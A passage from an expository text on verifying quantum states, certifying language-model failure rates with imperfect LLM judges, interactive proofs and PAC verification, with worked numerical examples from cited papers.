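More tests help only if the target is still the state most likely to pass. Lan Zhang and colleagues prove that the pass rate identifies the target if and only if the target is still an eigenvector of the noisy Ω with the largest eigenvalue and no other state shares that eigenvalue.

Stabilizer states meet both conditions if the readings of different qubits go wrong independently and plus turns into minus as often as minus turns into plus. A typical test for these states checks whether the number of minus results is even or odd, so two misreadings cancel out. If each of n readings is wrong with probability η, the target passes with probability

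(1 + (1 − 2η)^n) / 2.

With η = 3 percent, a test that reads five qubits passes the target 87 percent of the time. The pass rates of other states also move closer to 50 percent, but the target still has the highest pass rate.

A test that reads 100 qubits at the same error rate would pass the target only 50.1 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Large states therefore lose the advantage they have with perfect instruments. At a fixed error rate per qubit, the gap shrinks exponentially with the size of the system, so the number of tests would grow exponentially, not polynomially as Lan Zhang and colleagues conclude.

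Other kinds of noise can break the conditions. Lan Zhang and colleagues simulate a three-qubit target called a W state, measured by an instrument that makes two kinds of misreading at different rates, drawn at random between 0 and 30 percent. The noise shifts the peak in the pass rate away from the W state, so some states close to it pass at least as often as it does. Only states with an infidelity above about 3 percent are sure to pass less often than the target. An experimenter with this instrument who wants to detect an infidelity of 1 percent needs different tests or better hardware, because more of the same tests would not help.

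### Sources that correlate their outputs

All these calculations treat the copies as independent. A supplier could instead toss a coin and send a batch of either all perfect or all useless copies. If the batch passes, the experimenter may conclude that the source is good, although half its batches are useless.

One response is to limit the claim to the copies she measured. *Certifying quantum states without independence assumptions* (2026) proves that the average result of N tests comes close to the average expected value for the states in that run, however the source correlates them. For tests with two outcomes, N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) is enough, where ε is now the allowed error in the average pass rate. That is about 18,400 tests for an error of 0.01 and δ = 5 percent. The proof works because the difference between each result and its expected value averages to zero, whatever happened in earlier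 rounds. But the tests destroy every copy, and most users want a copy they can still use.

Zhu and Hayashi therefore have the supplier hand over N + 1 systems, which may be correlated or entangled in any way. The experimenter keeps one at random and tests the others. If they all pass, she uses the one she kept. The protocol guarantees that if the supplier uses any strategy with at least probability δ of passing, the kept system's infidelity after a pass is at most ε.

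An ideal test performs surprisingly badly here. Suppose the supplier hides one bad copy among N good ones. The bad copy would fail if tested, so the batch passes only if the experimenter happens to keep that copy for use. This has a probability of only 1/(N + 1), but whenever it happens, the copy she uses is bad. The supplier can raise the overall chance of passing by sometimes sending an entirely good batch. To defend against this mixture, the experimenter needs (1 − δ)/(εδ) tests, or 9,900 for ε = δ = 1 percent. If the copies were independent, 459 tests would be enough.

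She can do better with a test that lets some bad copies through. Suppose a bad copy passes each test with probability λ. A batch with one bad copy then often passes even though the bad copy was tested, and in that case the kept copy is good. To do as much harm as before, the supplier has to include more bad copies, say m, which all pass with probability only about λ^m. For the batch to pass with probability δ, m can be at most about ln δ / ln λ.

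If the kept copy is one of the bad ones, there is one fewer bad copy to get past the tests, so the batch is 1/λ times as likely to pass. A batch that passes therefore leaves her with a bad copy with probability of about m/(λN). Setting this equal to ε gives

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (ε λ ln(1/λ)).

The number is smallest when λ = 1/e, or about 0.37. With that λ and ε = δ = 1 percent, it is about 1,250, an eighth of what the ideal test requires.

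An experimenter whose tests are too strict can reach this value by adding a *trivial test*, which accepts everything. With an ideal test, she would skip the measurement on a random 37 percent of the copies and record a pass. For tests with gap ν, Zhu and Hayashi recommend the trivial test with probability ν/e, and prove that the number of tests then satisfies

N < ln(1/((1 − ε)δ)) / ((1 − ν + ν²/e) νε).

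When ε and δ are both at most 10 percent, this is at most three times the number for independent copies. The singlet tests need almost no adjustment, because they already accept a third of bad copies.

Adding random passes helps only because every kind of bad copy still has a substantial chance of failing. With a blind spot like the tax program's, there would be no guarantee.

### How many failures to allow

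Requiring every test to pass is a problem in practice because real sources are never perfect. Li, Zhu and Hayashi (2023), in *Robust and efficient verification of graph states in blind measurement-based quantum computation*, study a client who wants to run a quantum computation but can only measure single particles. A server prepares a large entangled state, called a graph state, and sends it to her. She computes by measuring this state, and the server learns nothing about what she computed. Before she starts, she has to verify that the server sent the right state.

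Suppose she wants an infidelity of at most 1 percent with δ = 1 percent, uses tests that accept half of all bad copies, and allows no failures. She then needs about 1,320 tests. An honest server whose copies have an infidelity of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would pass them all less than 4 percent of the time, so she would have to repeat the whole procedure about 27 times on average before accepting.

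Li and colleagues therefore let her accept if at most k tests fail. A larger k makes the scheme more *robust*, meaning that it accepts good but imperfect sources more often. It also makes soundness harder to achieve, because the scheme accepts bad sources more often too. For a given number of tests, there may be no k that satisfies both requirements, in which case she needs more tests.

In their terms, a scheme has robustness r if it has at least a 1 − δ probability of accepting independent copies whose infidelity is at most rε. For r = 1/2 and the same targets as before, their proof guarantees that about 73,500 tests are enough, with up to 245 failures allowed. An honest server at half the infidelity limit would cause about 184 failures on average, and a source exactly at the limit would cause about 368. Their numerical calculations lower the requirement to at most about 31,000 tests. Even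 if she could assume that the copies were independent, she would need up to about 19,000, so most of the extra tests are needed to tolerate imperfect copies, and guarding against an adversary less than doubles the number.

The number of tests still grows only as 1/ε, even though good sources now fail some tests. A smaller ε means a smaller tolerated failure rate, so the random variation shrinks along with the difference she has to detect. Measurement noise, by contrast, doesn't shrink with ε. The number of tests rises steeply as r approaches 1, because she then has to separate two nearly equal failure rates. By the formula Li and colleagues prove, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of tests by 25.

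Their proof reduces the quantum problem to a classical one in which each copy counts as either good or bad, a good copy always passes, and a bad copy passes with probability λ. The same numbers therefore apply to any batch of outputs that fits this description, including answers from a language model. But few checkers of such answers would meet the requirements, which are to accept every correct answer and to accept every kind of wrong answer with the same probability.

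### An experiment with a dishonest source

*Experimental Verification of Entangled States in the Adversarial Scenario* (Wen-Hao Zhang, Zihao Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on singlet pairs of photons, produced with a laser and a crystal. To simulate a dishonest supplier, a modulator could alter one photon of a pair up to 1,000 times per second. The verifier switched among the X, Y and Z tests up to a million times per second, so that the test was chosen randomly and separately for each pair. Two quantum random-number generators controlled the modulator and the choice of tests.

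The researchers compared two ways of turning test results into a *certificate*, a lower limit on fidelity. The standard certificate assumes independent copies and applies to the average copy from the source. The defensive one allows for any correlation among the copies and applies to the copy that the verifier keeps.

In the first attack, the source sent a batch of 101 singlets with probability 2/3 and a batch of 101 completely random pairs with probability 1/3. The singlets had a fidelity of about 98 percent and random pairs have 25 percent, so the average is about 74 percent. With four failures allowed in 100 tests, the standard formula would certify about 94 percent. In the experiment, the kept pair's average fidelity was well below the standard certificate but only slightly above the defensive certificate, which was still valid.

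The second attack hid one altered pair at a random position among otherwise good ones, and the verifier allowed one failure. A batch of six with one pair altered as much as possible has an average fidelity of at most 83 percent, yet it nearly always passes because the altered pair can cause only one failure. The standard certificate was again often too high. The defensive certificate was consistently a little below the measured fidelity of the kept pair, as it should be.

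With an honest source, 1,000 tests certified a fidelity of at least 97 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the standard method did about as well. The certified infidelity fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests for the first 100 tests, then leveled off because the pairs had flaws that more tests could only measure more precisely.

Even a state with 97 percent fidelity can give measurement probabilities that differ from the target's by up to 17 percentage points. Li and colleagues point out that a state with infidelity ε can shift the probability of a measurement result by up to √ε, and here ε is 3 percent. An experimenter who can accept a shift of at most one percentage point needs an infidelity of no more than 0.01 percent. Verifying that with the singlet tests and independent copies would take about 45,000 tests without a failure for δ = 5 percent, and the source would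 have to be much better than this one.

The experiment also did not test some of the theory's assumptions. The supplier's and verifier's controls ran in the same computer program, and the attacks came from a short list the researchers chose. They also estimated the "true" fidelities from the pass rates of the same three tests, so an unnoticed fault in the measuring apparatus would have affected both the certificates and the values they were compared with.

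### What the theorems assume

The theorems require that (1) there is one known target, (2) the target passes the tests at a known rate, either 100 percent or λ₀, (3) distance from the target is defined, and every state farther away than ε passes measurably less often, and (4) the experimenter knows what her measuring devices do. The first three conditions usually fail for a research summary, which has many acceptable versions and no clear standard of correctness. Physicists can relax the first condition somewhat by verifying that a state lies within a subspace of acceptable states.

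The last condition is a problem in physics too. Li and colleagues suggest that the client calibrate her devices first. They also show how to treat measurement noise as a flaw in the source, which works if the same noise process precedes every measurement. The noise then uses up part of the infidelity she was willing to accept. They say that the case where noise differs between measurement settings needs further study.

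Wang and Hayashi (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Entangled Measurements with Local States*, test the measuring device instead of the state. In each round, the experimenter prepares a randomly chosen state and feeds it to the device, which passes if it returns a result that an ideal device could have given. A correct device always passes, and for several important kinds of measurement the number of tests follows the same formula as for states, with its own gap. The test states can be simple unentangled ones, which increases the number of tests only by a constant factor. But the experimenter now has to trust the equipment that prepares the states.

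*Device-independent* verification requires no trust in the source or the measuring devices. The experimenter treats them as sealed boxes and looks only at their inputs and outputs. Gočanin, Šupić and Dakić (2022), in *Sample-efficient device-independent quantum state verification and certification*, describe a game for three boxes that are supposed to share a three-particle entangled state called a GHZ state. In each round, the experimenter gives each box a 0 or a 1, choosing at random from four allowed combinations. Each box answers 0 or 1, and the combination determines whether the sum of the answers must be odd or even for the boxes to win. Boxes that share only a plan made in advance can win at most three rounds in four on average, while boxes that share a GHZ state and make the right measurements can win every round.

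A near-perfect score therefore shows that the boxes hold something close to a GHZ state. It cannot show the state's exact form, because rotating each particle and adjusting its measurement to match would produce the same answers. For this reason, Gočanin and colleagues replace fidelity with *extractability*, the highest fidelity that separate operations on each particle could achieve.

When the experimenter doesn't trust her measuring devices, the number of rounds she needs follows the same pattern as with noise. It grows as 1/ε for the GHZ state, with which perfect equipment can win every round, and as 1/ε² for targets with which even perfect equipment sometimes loses. The 1/ε² growth applies to the best-known game for pairs such as the singlet, because perfect equipment wins only about 85 percent of its rounds.

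Verifying whole computations can take far more resources. Li and colleagues cite a device-independent protocol whose communication grows as a power of the size of the computation, with an exponent above 2,048. Another needs a number of samples that grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of qubits. Gočanin and colleagues can verify the states that a correlated source emitted during the test, but their certificate for unmeasured copies requires independent rounds. The boxes must also be unable to communicate during a round, because boxes that share their questions can win every time without any quantum state.

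## Certifying an error rate with a judge that makes mistakes

A reviewer who uses a language model as a judge has to estimate its τ and f by comparing some of its verdicts with human labels, and a few hundred labels give only rough estimates. Developers often skip this step. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations typically report the judge's score without a confidence interval.

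Feng and colleagues test whether a model's true failure rate R is below a limit α, using a few outputs labeled by people and thousands labeled by a judge. The limit α plays the same role as ε in earlier sections. To *certify* a model is to conclude from the test that R is below α. If R is actually at or above α, the probability of certifying the model should be at most δ, here 5 percent.

### From failures to flags

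The judge flags a wrong output with probability 1 − f and a correct one with probability 1 − τ. The share of all outputs that it flags is therefore, on average,

R(1 − f) + (1 − R)(1 − τ) = (1 − τ) + (τ − f)R.

If τ is larger than f, this share rises with R. The failure rate is then below α exactly when the flagged share is below the *adjusted limit*

α' = (1 − τ) + (τ − f)α.

Suppose α is 5 percent, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The judge flags 10 percent of a perfect model's outputs and 14 percent of the outputs of a model at the limit, so α' is 14 percent. A reviewer who treated every flag as a failure would reject even the perfect model. If the judge instead never flagged correct outputs but missed half the wrong ones, the same reviewer would accept a model that fails 9 percent of the time, because the judge would flag only 4.5 percent of its outputs.

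### The cost of estimating the judge's error rates

If the reviewer knew τ and f exactly, 10,000 judged outputs would be enough. The flagged share would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points, and the reviewer could certify any model with a flagged share below 13.4 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 2 percent has an average flagged share of 11.6 percent and would almost always pass, while a model with a 4 percent rate would pass about three times in four.

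Suppose the reviewer has to estimate both rates from 200 human-labeled outputs, 10 of them failures. The judge wrongly flags about 19 of the 190 correct outputs, so the estimated false alarm rate is 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. That is large when only 4 points separate a perfect model from an unacceptable one.

Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for this. With n judged outputs, m₁ human-labeled failures and m₀ human-labeled correct outputs, their test certifies the model if the flagged share is below

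c = α' − z √( α'(1 − α')/n + α² f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − α)² τ(1 − τ)/m₀ ),

where z is 1.645 for δ = 5 percent, and the reviewer puts in the estimated values of τ and f. The first term under the root is the random variation in the flagged share. The second and third are the uncertainty in f and τ. Their weights come from writing the adjusted limit as α(1 − f) + (1 − α)(1 − τ), where an error in f counts only α times and an error in τ counts 1 − α times.

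In the example, the three terms are 0.000012, 0.000023 and 0.000428. The square root of their sum is 2.15 percentage points, so the threshold is 14 − 1.645 × 2.15, or about 10.5 percent. The model with a 2 percent failure rate is above it at 11.6 percent, and the test certifies it only about 30 percent of the time. (Ten failures in 200 is typical of a model at the limit. A random sample from the 2 percent model would contain about four, which lowers the threshold only to 10.4 percent.)

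Even an unlimited number of judged outputs would raise the threshold by only 0.05 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 190 correct outputs that people labeled. The reviewer would need about 1,150 human labels to have an 80 percent chance of certifying the 2 percent model. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference the test has to detect, as it does for noisy quantum measurements.

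The guarantee also allows the risk of false certification to exceed 5 percent, although Feng and colleagues describe that risk as strictly controlled. Their theorem adds error terms to the 5 percent that shrink only as 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀, multiplied by constants they do not specify. With ten human-labeled failures, one of these terms is a constant times 0.32. They acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare or the human-labeled set is extremely small.

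### When human labels alone do better

The reviewer could also ignore the judge and count failures among the 200 human labels. For α = 5 percent, this test certifies the model if at most four of the 200 are failures. A model at the limit passes less than 3 percent of the time, and the model with a 2 percent failure rate passes about 63 percent of the time. Adding 10,000 judge verdicts in the way described above therefore halves the chance of certifying a good model.

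This happens because the judge-based test uses the human labels only to estimate τ and f. It discards the most direct evidence about the model, which is how many of the 200 outputs failed. Feng and colleagues prove that for large samples their test beats human labels alone if and only if

(τ − f)² > [ α² f(1 − f)/R + (1 − α)² τ(1 − τ)/(1 − R) ] / ( R(1 − R) ).

In the example, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is about 4.8. The left side can never exceed 1, so the condition is far from satisfied. The condition also depends on R, which the reviewer is trying to find out, so using it to choose a method requires guessing R.

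False alarms do the most damage when failures are rare, because almost all outputs are then correct and any of them could be wrongly flagged. With 200 human labels and f = 0.1, the judge would have to wrongly flag at most about 2 percent of correct outputs, instead of 10 percent, to match a test that uses the human labels alone. One way to reduce false alarms is to use two judges and count only the outputs that both flag. If their errors were independent, τ would rise to 0.99 and f to 0.19. The chance of certifying the model with a 2 percent failure rate would then rise from 30 to about 63 percent, which is no better than the human-only test. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

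The judge is much more useful when the limit is high. Feng and colleagues simulate a limit of 25 percent with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. If the judge has τ = 0.95 and f = 0.05 and the model fails 18 percent of the time, their formulas give the judge-based test about an 87 percent chance of certifying the model, compared with about 50 percent for human labels alone. A reviewer who knew τ and f exactly would almost always certify it. When they lowered τ to 0.5 and kept f at 0.05, the judge-based test did no better than human labels alone, and sometimes worse.

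They also ran the tests on three public datasets, redrawing the samples 1,000 times for each combination of model and judge. They used Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets) to certify small language models that classify toxic or hateful text, and SafeRLHF to certify the safety of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

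The rate of false certification stayed near or below 5 percent. An accurate judge reduced the number of good models refused, and it helped more when the classifier under test was weak. With poor judges, human labels alone did better. A test given the exact values of τ and f beat every practical method on all three datasets, often by a wide margin. But one of the classifiers mislabeled about 41 percent of the tweets, so these results are weak evidence about certifying a model that fails a few percent of the time.

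Feng and colleagues narrow this gap by restricting the estimates of τ and f to a range that the reviewer already believes contains the true rates. This helped most when there were fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true rates lie outside the range, the test may certify bad models too often.

### What 25 labels can do

One of their worked examples shows how a small set of human labels can lead to a wrong certification. The model's true failure rate was 41 percent, above the limit of 30 percent, so it should not have passed. Among 25 human-labeled tweets, the judge flagged every failure and 53 percent of the correct outputs, which put the adjusted limit at 67 percent. The judge flagged only 44.7 percent of the larger set, which was below that limit, so the model passed. It would have failed a test that used only the human labels, since 32 percent of the 25 tweets were failures.

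The reviewer could have noticed the mistake. If the judge flagged 53 percent of correct outputs and every wrong one, it would have flagged at least 53 percent of the larger set, but it flagged only 44.7 percent. Solving for the failure rate gives (0.447 − 0.529)/0.471, or minus 17 percent. A failure rate can't be negative, so at least one of the estimates is badly off. In three other samples of 25 from the same data, with the same judge, the estimated false alarm rate was 0, 8 and 16 percent. Feng and colleagues chose these four samples to illustrate disagreements between the methods, so they may vary more than usual.

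Estimating τ as 1 is also dangerous, because τ(1 − τ) is then zero and the formula leaves out the uncertainty in τ, as if the reviewer knew that the judge never raises a false alarm.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) keeps the failure count that the judge-based test throws away. It starts from the failure rate in the human sample and adjusts it:

estimated R = human failure rate + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the human set).

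If both sets are random samples of the same outputs, the judge flags the same share of each on average, so the adjustment introduces no bias. If the judge flags a smaller share of the human set than of the large set, the human set probably contains too few failures by chance, and the adjustment raises the estimate.

The original method sets λ = 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. With a useless judge, the best λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the tax-style example with τ = 0.9, f = 0.1 and R = 2 percent, the best λ is about 0.15. The 10,000 judge verdicts then reduce the variance by 12 percent, as much as about 27 extra human labels would. With a stronger judge (τ = 0.99 and f = 0.05), they would be equivalent to about 300 extra labels. Setting λ = 1 with the weaker judge would make the variance almost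 five times that of the human labels alone.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares PPI with the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, an older method from medical testing. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the failure rate by subtracting 1 − τ from the flagged share and dividing the result by τ − f. Feng and colleagues' test is equivalent to checking that this estimate is below α by a safety margin. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than even the original PPI, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ.

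They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They treated a random 10 percent of the 414 to 494 votes per model pair as human labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits. In some cases, none of the 90 percent confidence intervals from the judges' uncorrected verdicts contained the true win rate. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were almost useless because they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about 90 percent of the time, as they should. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges, whose discrimination gaps were only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added little or nothing.

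Feng and colleagues found that PPI usually certified more good models than their own test, especially with poor judges, though some versions of PPI certified fewer when the judge was very accurate. They defend their test as a way to diagnose and choose judges, because it makes τ and f explicit. When failures are rare, their test also lets the reviewer add known failures from elsewhere to improve the estimate of f, provided the judge is as accurate on them as on the model's own failures. Adding them to the human sample in PPI would bias the estimated failure rate.

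PPI can also exceed the intended risk at low failure rates. The version Feng and colleagues tested calculates its margin from the observed failure rate instead of the limit. With λ = 0 and 200 human labels, it certifies a model with up to six failures. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the 5 percent limit would pass about 12 percent of the time, more than twice the intended risk. A weak judge leads to a λ close to zero, so part of PPI's apparent advantage at low failure rates may come from a margin that is too small.

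### Outputs that fail together

All these tests assume independent samples. The assumption holds well enough when the reviewer draws individual outputs at random from a fixed batch, even if the producer's errors are correlated. It fails when the reviewer samples whole groups of related outputs.

Suppose the 200 human labels cover ten answers from each of 20 conversations, and the judge treats all the answers in a conversation alike because they share a style. The 190 correct answers then provide only 19 independent observations of the false alarm rate. The standard deviation of the estimated rate is about 7 points, but the formula still gives 2.2. A model at the 5 percent limit would have about a 29 percent chance of being certified, because that is the probability that the judge flags three or more of the 19 correct conversations. A producer that reuses the same phrasing, code or reasoning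 across many outputs can cause this without intending to deceive. The reviewer can avoid it by sampling one answer per conversation or by calculating the standard deviation from the variation between conversations.

Independence also fails if the certificate is meant to cover later outputs and the producer changes its behavior after the test, like the supplier who tossed a coin before each batch.

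### Judges that treat models differently

To save on human labels, a reviewer might measure τ and f on one model's outputs and reuse them for another. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for both. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a discrimination gap of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

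Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points behind, so the correction increased the error while still appearing precise. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true value.

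Fiedler recommends reporting each model's discrimination gap and the difference between the two gaps. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing error rates between models, but a small one does not make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

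The same problem can make certification unreliable. Suppose the reviewer measured τ = 0.9 on an older model, but the judge accepts 95 percent of the new model's correct outputs because they are better written. The test with 200 human labels would then certify a new model with a 6.4 percent failure rate about half the time, even though the limit is 5 percent. Larger samples make this worse. If the reviewer knew the judge's error rates on the older model exactly, the threshold would be 13.4 percent, and a new model with a 9 percent failure rate would pass 99 percent of the time.

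An adversarial producer can go further and make only errors that the judge misses, as in the tax example. The test then becomes more likely to certify the model as the model's failure rate rises.

The best protection is to draw the human labels at random from the batch the reviewer wants to certify, after the producer has handed it over. The estimates of τ and f then apply to that batch, whatever strategy the producer used. If the judge misses every failure, the reviewer will see this in the human labels, provided the sample contains enough failures. The reviewer also has to choose the judge using data other than these labels. Trying ten judges on the same 200 labels and keeping the one that certifies the model makes a false certificate more likely, since any of the ten could certify it by chance.

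This protection depends on the human labels being correct. Feng and colleagues assume they are, and leave open how to handle tasks such as safety judgments, where people disagree about which outputs are failures.

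## Guarantees when many different outputs are acceptable

A reviewer of research summaries lacks three things that a physicist testing photon pairs has: a test that every good pair passes, an agreed measure of how far a bad pair is from the target, and a discrimination gap that she can calculate in advance.

Theorists have proved guarantees even for tasks with many right answers. The verifier relies on something other than a fixed target, such as a formal claim, a supply of labeled data, a set of model solutions, or people's judgments about small steps.

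### Testing whether a quantum state belongs to a set

*Subspace verification* is the smallest change from verifying a fixed target. The source may emit any state in a chosen subspace, which is a set of quantum states that contains every quantum combination of its members. Fidelity becomes the probability that the source's output passes an ideal test of whether it is in the subspace. *Efficient Verification of Ground States of Frustration-Free Hamiltonians* (2022) shows that the formula for the number of tests is the same as for a fixed target if every state in the subspace always passes every test.

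That condition rules out many tests. Suppose a buyer of photon pairs needs only that the two results always differ in setting Z. The singlet qualifies, and so do the ordinary pairs that the dishonest supplier sent earlier. The buyer has to drop the X and Y tests, because the ordinary pairs fail them half the time. Only the Z test remains, and passing it doesn't show that the photons are entangled.

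The main use is in quantum error correction, where a computer encodes k qubits of information in a larger number of qubits, n, so that it can detect and correct errors. A tester wants to know whether the n qubits form a valid encoding, whatever information they hold. For the common *stabilizer codes*, a state is valid exactly when it passes n − k independent parity checks. This is similar to the conference schedule problem, where any schedule that meets all the requirements is acceptable.

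Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Verification of Stabilizer Code Subspaces with Local Measurements*, compare ways to sample these checks. The seven-qubit Steane code stores one qubit and has six checks. If the tester runs one of the six at random, a state that violates a single check fails one time in six, so the gap is 1/6, and she needs about 1,800 tests for ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent. If she instead draws one of the 63 combinations of checks at random, she detects any violation slightly more than half the time, as in Freivalds' check. She then needs only about 590 tests, but 63 different measurement settings. For codes of this type, she can also read many checks from the same measurement, which takes only two settings and about 600 tests.

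A pass shows that the state is a valid encoding, but the encoding may hold the wrong information, because no test detects an error that turns one valid encoding into another.

A set of acceptable states also makes distance harder to measure. In *Quantum subspace verification for error correction codes*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) allow for imperfect sources and find that a state's pass rate depends on the kind of error as well as its size. Suppose one source has an infidelity of 0.2 percent and its bad part violates all six checks of the Steane code, while a second has an infidelity of 1 percent but its bad part violates only one check. If the tester runs one check at random, the first source fails 0.2 percent of tests and the second fails 0.17 percent. The worse source passes more often, and running more tests would not change these rates.

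With this method, the tester can separate good sources from bad ones only if the infidelity she tolerates is less than a sixth of the infidelity she wants to detect. Testing random combinations of checks avoids this problem because every violation then causes a failure about equally often. A reviewer who scores schedules by the share of requirements they meet runs into the same problem, since a schedule that breaks one essential requirement can outscore one that breaks several minor ones.

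Chen and colleagues show that for one broad family of codes, a tester who can only measure qubits one at a time has no suitable set of tests that every valid state always passes. In that case, their bound on the number of tests grows with the square of n − k.

### Interactive proofs check a claim

A verifier can also do without a target by checking a claim about an output. "This schedule has no conflicts" is true of many schedules, and the verifier accepts any of them. Completeness then requires only that, for each true claim, at least one prover strategy is likely to convince the verifier. Soundness limits the chance that any strategy convinces it of a false claim, however much computing power the prover has. The convincing strategy doesn't have to be specified in advance.

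If the claim is that a good schedule exists, the prover can show one. Interaction is useful for claims that no single example can prove, such as "no schedule meets all the requirements". Suppose m bits describe a schedule, and a polynomial g equals 1 when the schedule is valid and 0 when it isn't. Then the claim is that the sum of g over all 2^m inputs is zero. The *sum-check protocol* lets a prover demonstrate the value of such a sum without the verifier adding up the terms.

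For example, the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy has the values 0, 1, 2 and 6 at the four inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1, so the prover claims a sum of 9.

1. The prover adds up g over y only and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
2. The verifier draws a random number, say x = 5. The prover's expression gives 36 there, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
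3. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 10 + 16y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. The verifier draws y = 3. The prover's expression gives 58, and the verifier computes g(5, 3) directly and also gets 58.

A prover who claimed 10 would have to send a different expression in step 1, since the true one adds up to 9. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the prover starts the next round with another false claim unless the verifier happens to draw that point. The same reasoning applies to each later round, until the verifier computes g directly and finds that the last claim is false.

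Shu and colleagues use sum-check in their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, with up to 400 variables. The prover sends polynomials of degree at most five, and the verifier draws from about 2^61 numbers. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2,000/2^61, or less than one in 10^15, even though the sum has up to 2^400 terms. All six multi-round protocols in the benchmark have a soundness error below 2^-23, about one in eight million. In five of them, a prover that follows the right strategy always succeeds, and in the sixth it fails less than once in ten billion attempts.

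The AI agents often failed to find or carry out that strategy. Each had ten minutes and one attempt per case. Scores ranged from 22 for Kimi K3 to 62 for GPT-5.6 Sol across the benchmark's 100 cases, which also include one-message proofs and formal proofs in existing software. On the 40 multi-round cases, scores ranged from 3 to 24. On 18 of the one-message cases, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 when it could write and run code and 2 when it could not.

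Advice also helped, but only if it was specific. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 9 of the 40 multi-round cases without advice, and still 9 with general directions for solving this kind of problem. It solved 14 with practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages, and 22 with a strategy for the particular problem. A user who relied on these protocols today would rarely accept a false claim but would reject many true ones.

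All the claims in the benchmark are true, so the scores don't measure how well agents would cheat. This matters little for soundness, because the proofs cover every possible strategy. The larger limitation is that the protocols need a formally stated claim, which rules out research summaries.

### Accepting any model close to the best

When a company trains a model for a client, many different models would be good enough. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the guarantee from the earlier example of the $1,000,000 model, called *PAC verification*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It compares the delivered model's *loss*, the probability that it mislabels a random new example, with the loss of the best model in an agreed class. The client questions the company and draws some labeled examples of her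 own, hoping to need fewer examples than training would take.

If she knows that some model in the class makes no errors, checking the delivered model can take far fewer examples than learning a good one. She only has to measure the delivered model's loss, which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples however complex the class is. Learning a good model takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is and has no upper limit.

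She usually doesn't know how good the best model is. A delivered model with a loss of 15 percent could be the best in its class or much worse than another model in the class, and she can't find out which by measuring its loss more precisely.

Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the client then needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every class, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. For example, the labels of d inputs might be either fair coin tosses or slightly biased, in a direction that differs from input to input. No model can have a loss below 50 percent in the first case, but a model that knows the directions has a loss of 50 percent minus ε in the second. A dishonest prover could hide the directions and claim that the labels are fair coin tosses, so the client has to tell the two cases apart herself.

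A single label at each input looks like a coin toss in both cases, so she can tell the cases apart only by comparing labels for the same input. Two such labels agree with probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second. She needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ such pairs to detect the difference. Since m random examples contain about m²/(2d) pairs, m has to be on the order of √d/ε².

For one simple class, Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol that comes close to this limit. The models in this class label a number between 0 and 1 as positive if it falls into one of d intervals. The company divides the range into d/ε cells, each equally likely to contain a random example, and sends the client a table showing how the labels are distributed over the cells. The client tests the table's accuracy on her own examples and can then find a good set of intervals from the table alone. She needs on the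 order of √d/ε^2.5 examples for a fixed δ.

Ignoring constant factors, for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 this comes to about 32,000 examples, compared with about a million to learn the model directly. But the honest company needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, or 10^12, a million times more than learning would take. The client's saving is worthwhile only if data costs the company almost nothing.

For other classes, verification takes about as many examples as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one where the two numbers are equal up to a logarithmic factor, if the client has to end up with a model from the agreed class. Verification can also change the type of data the client needs, rather than the amount. For another class, the company has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the client needs only random examples.

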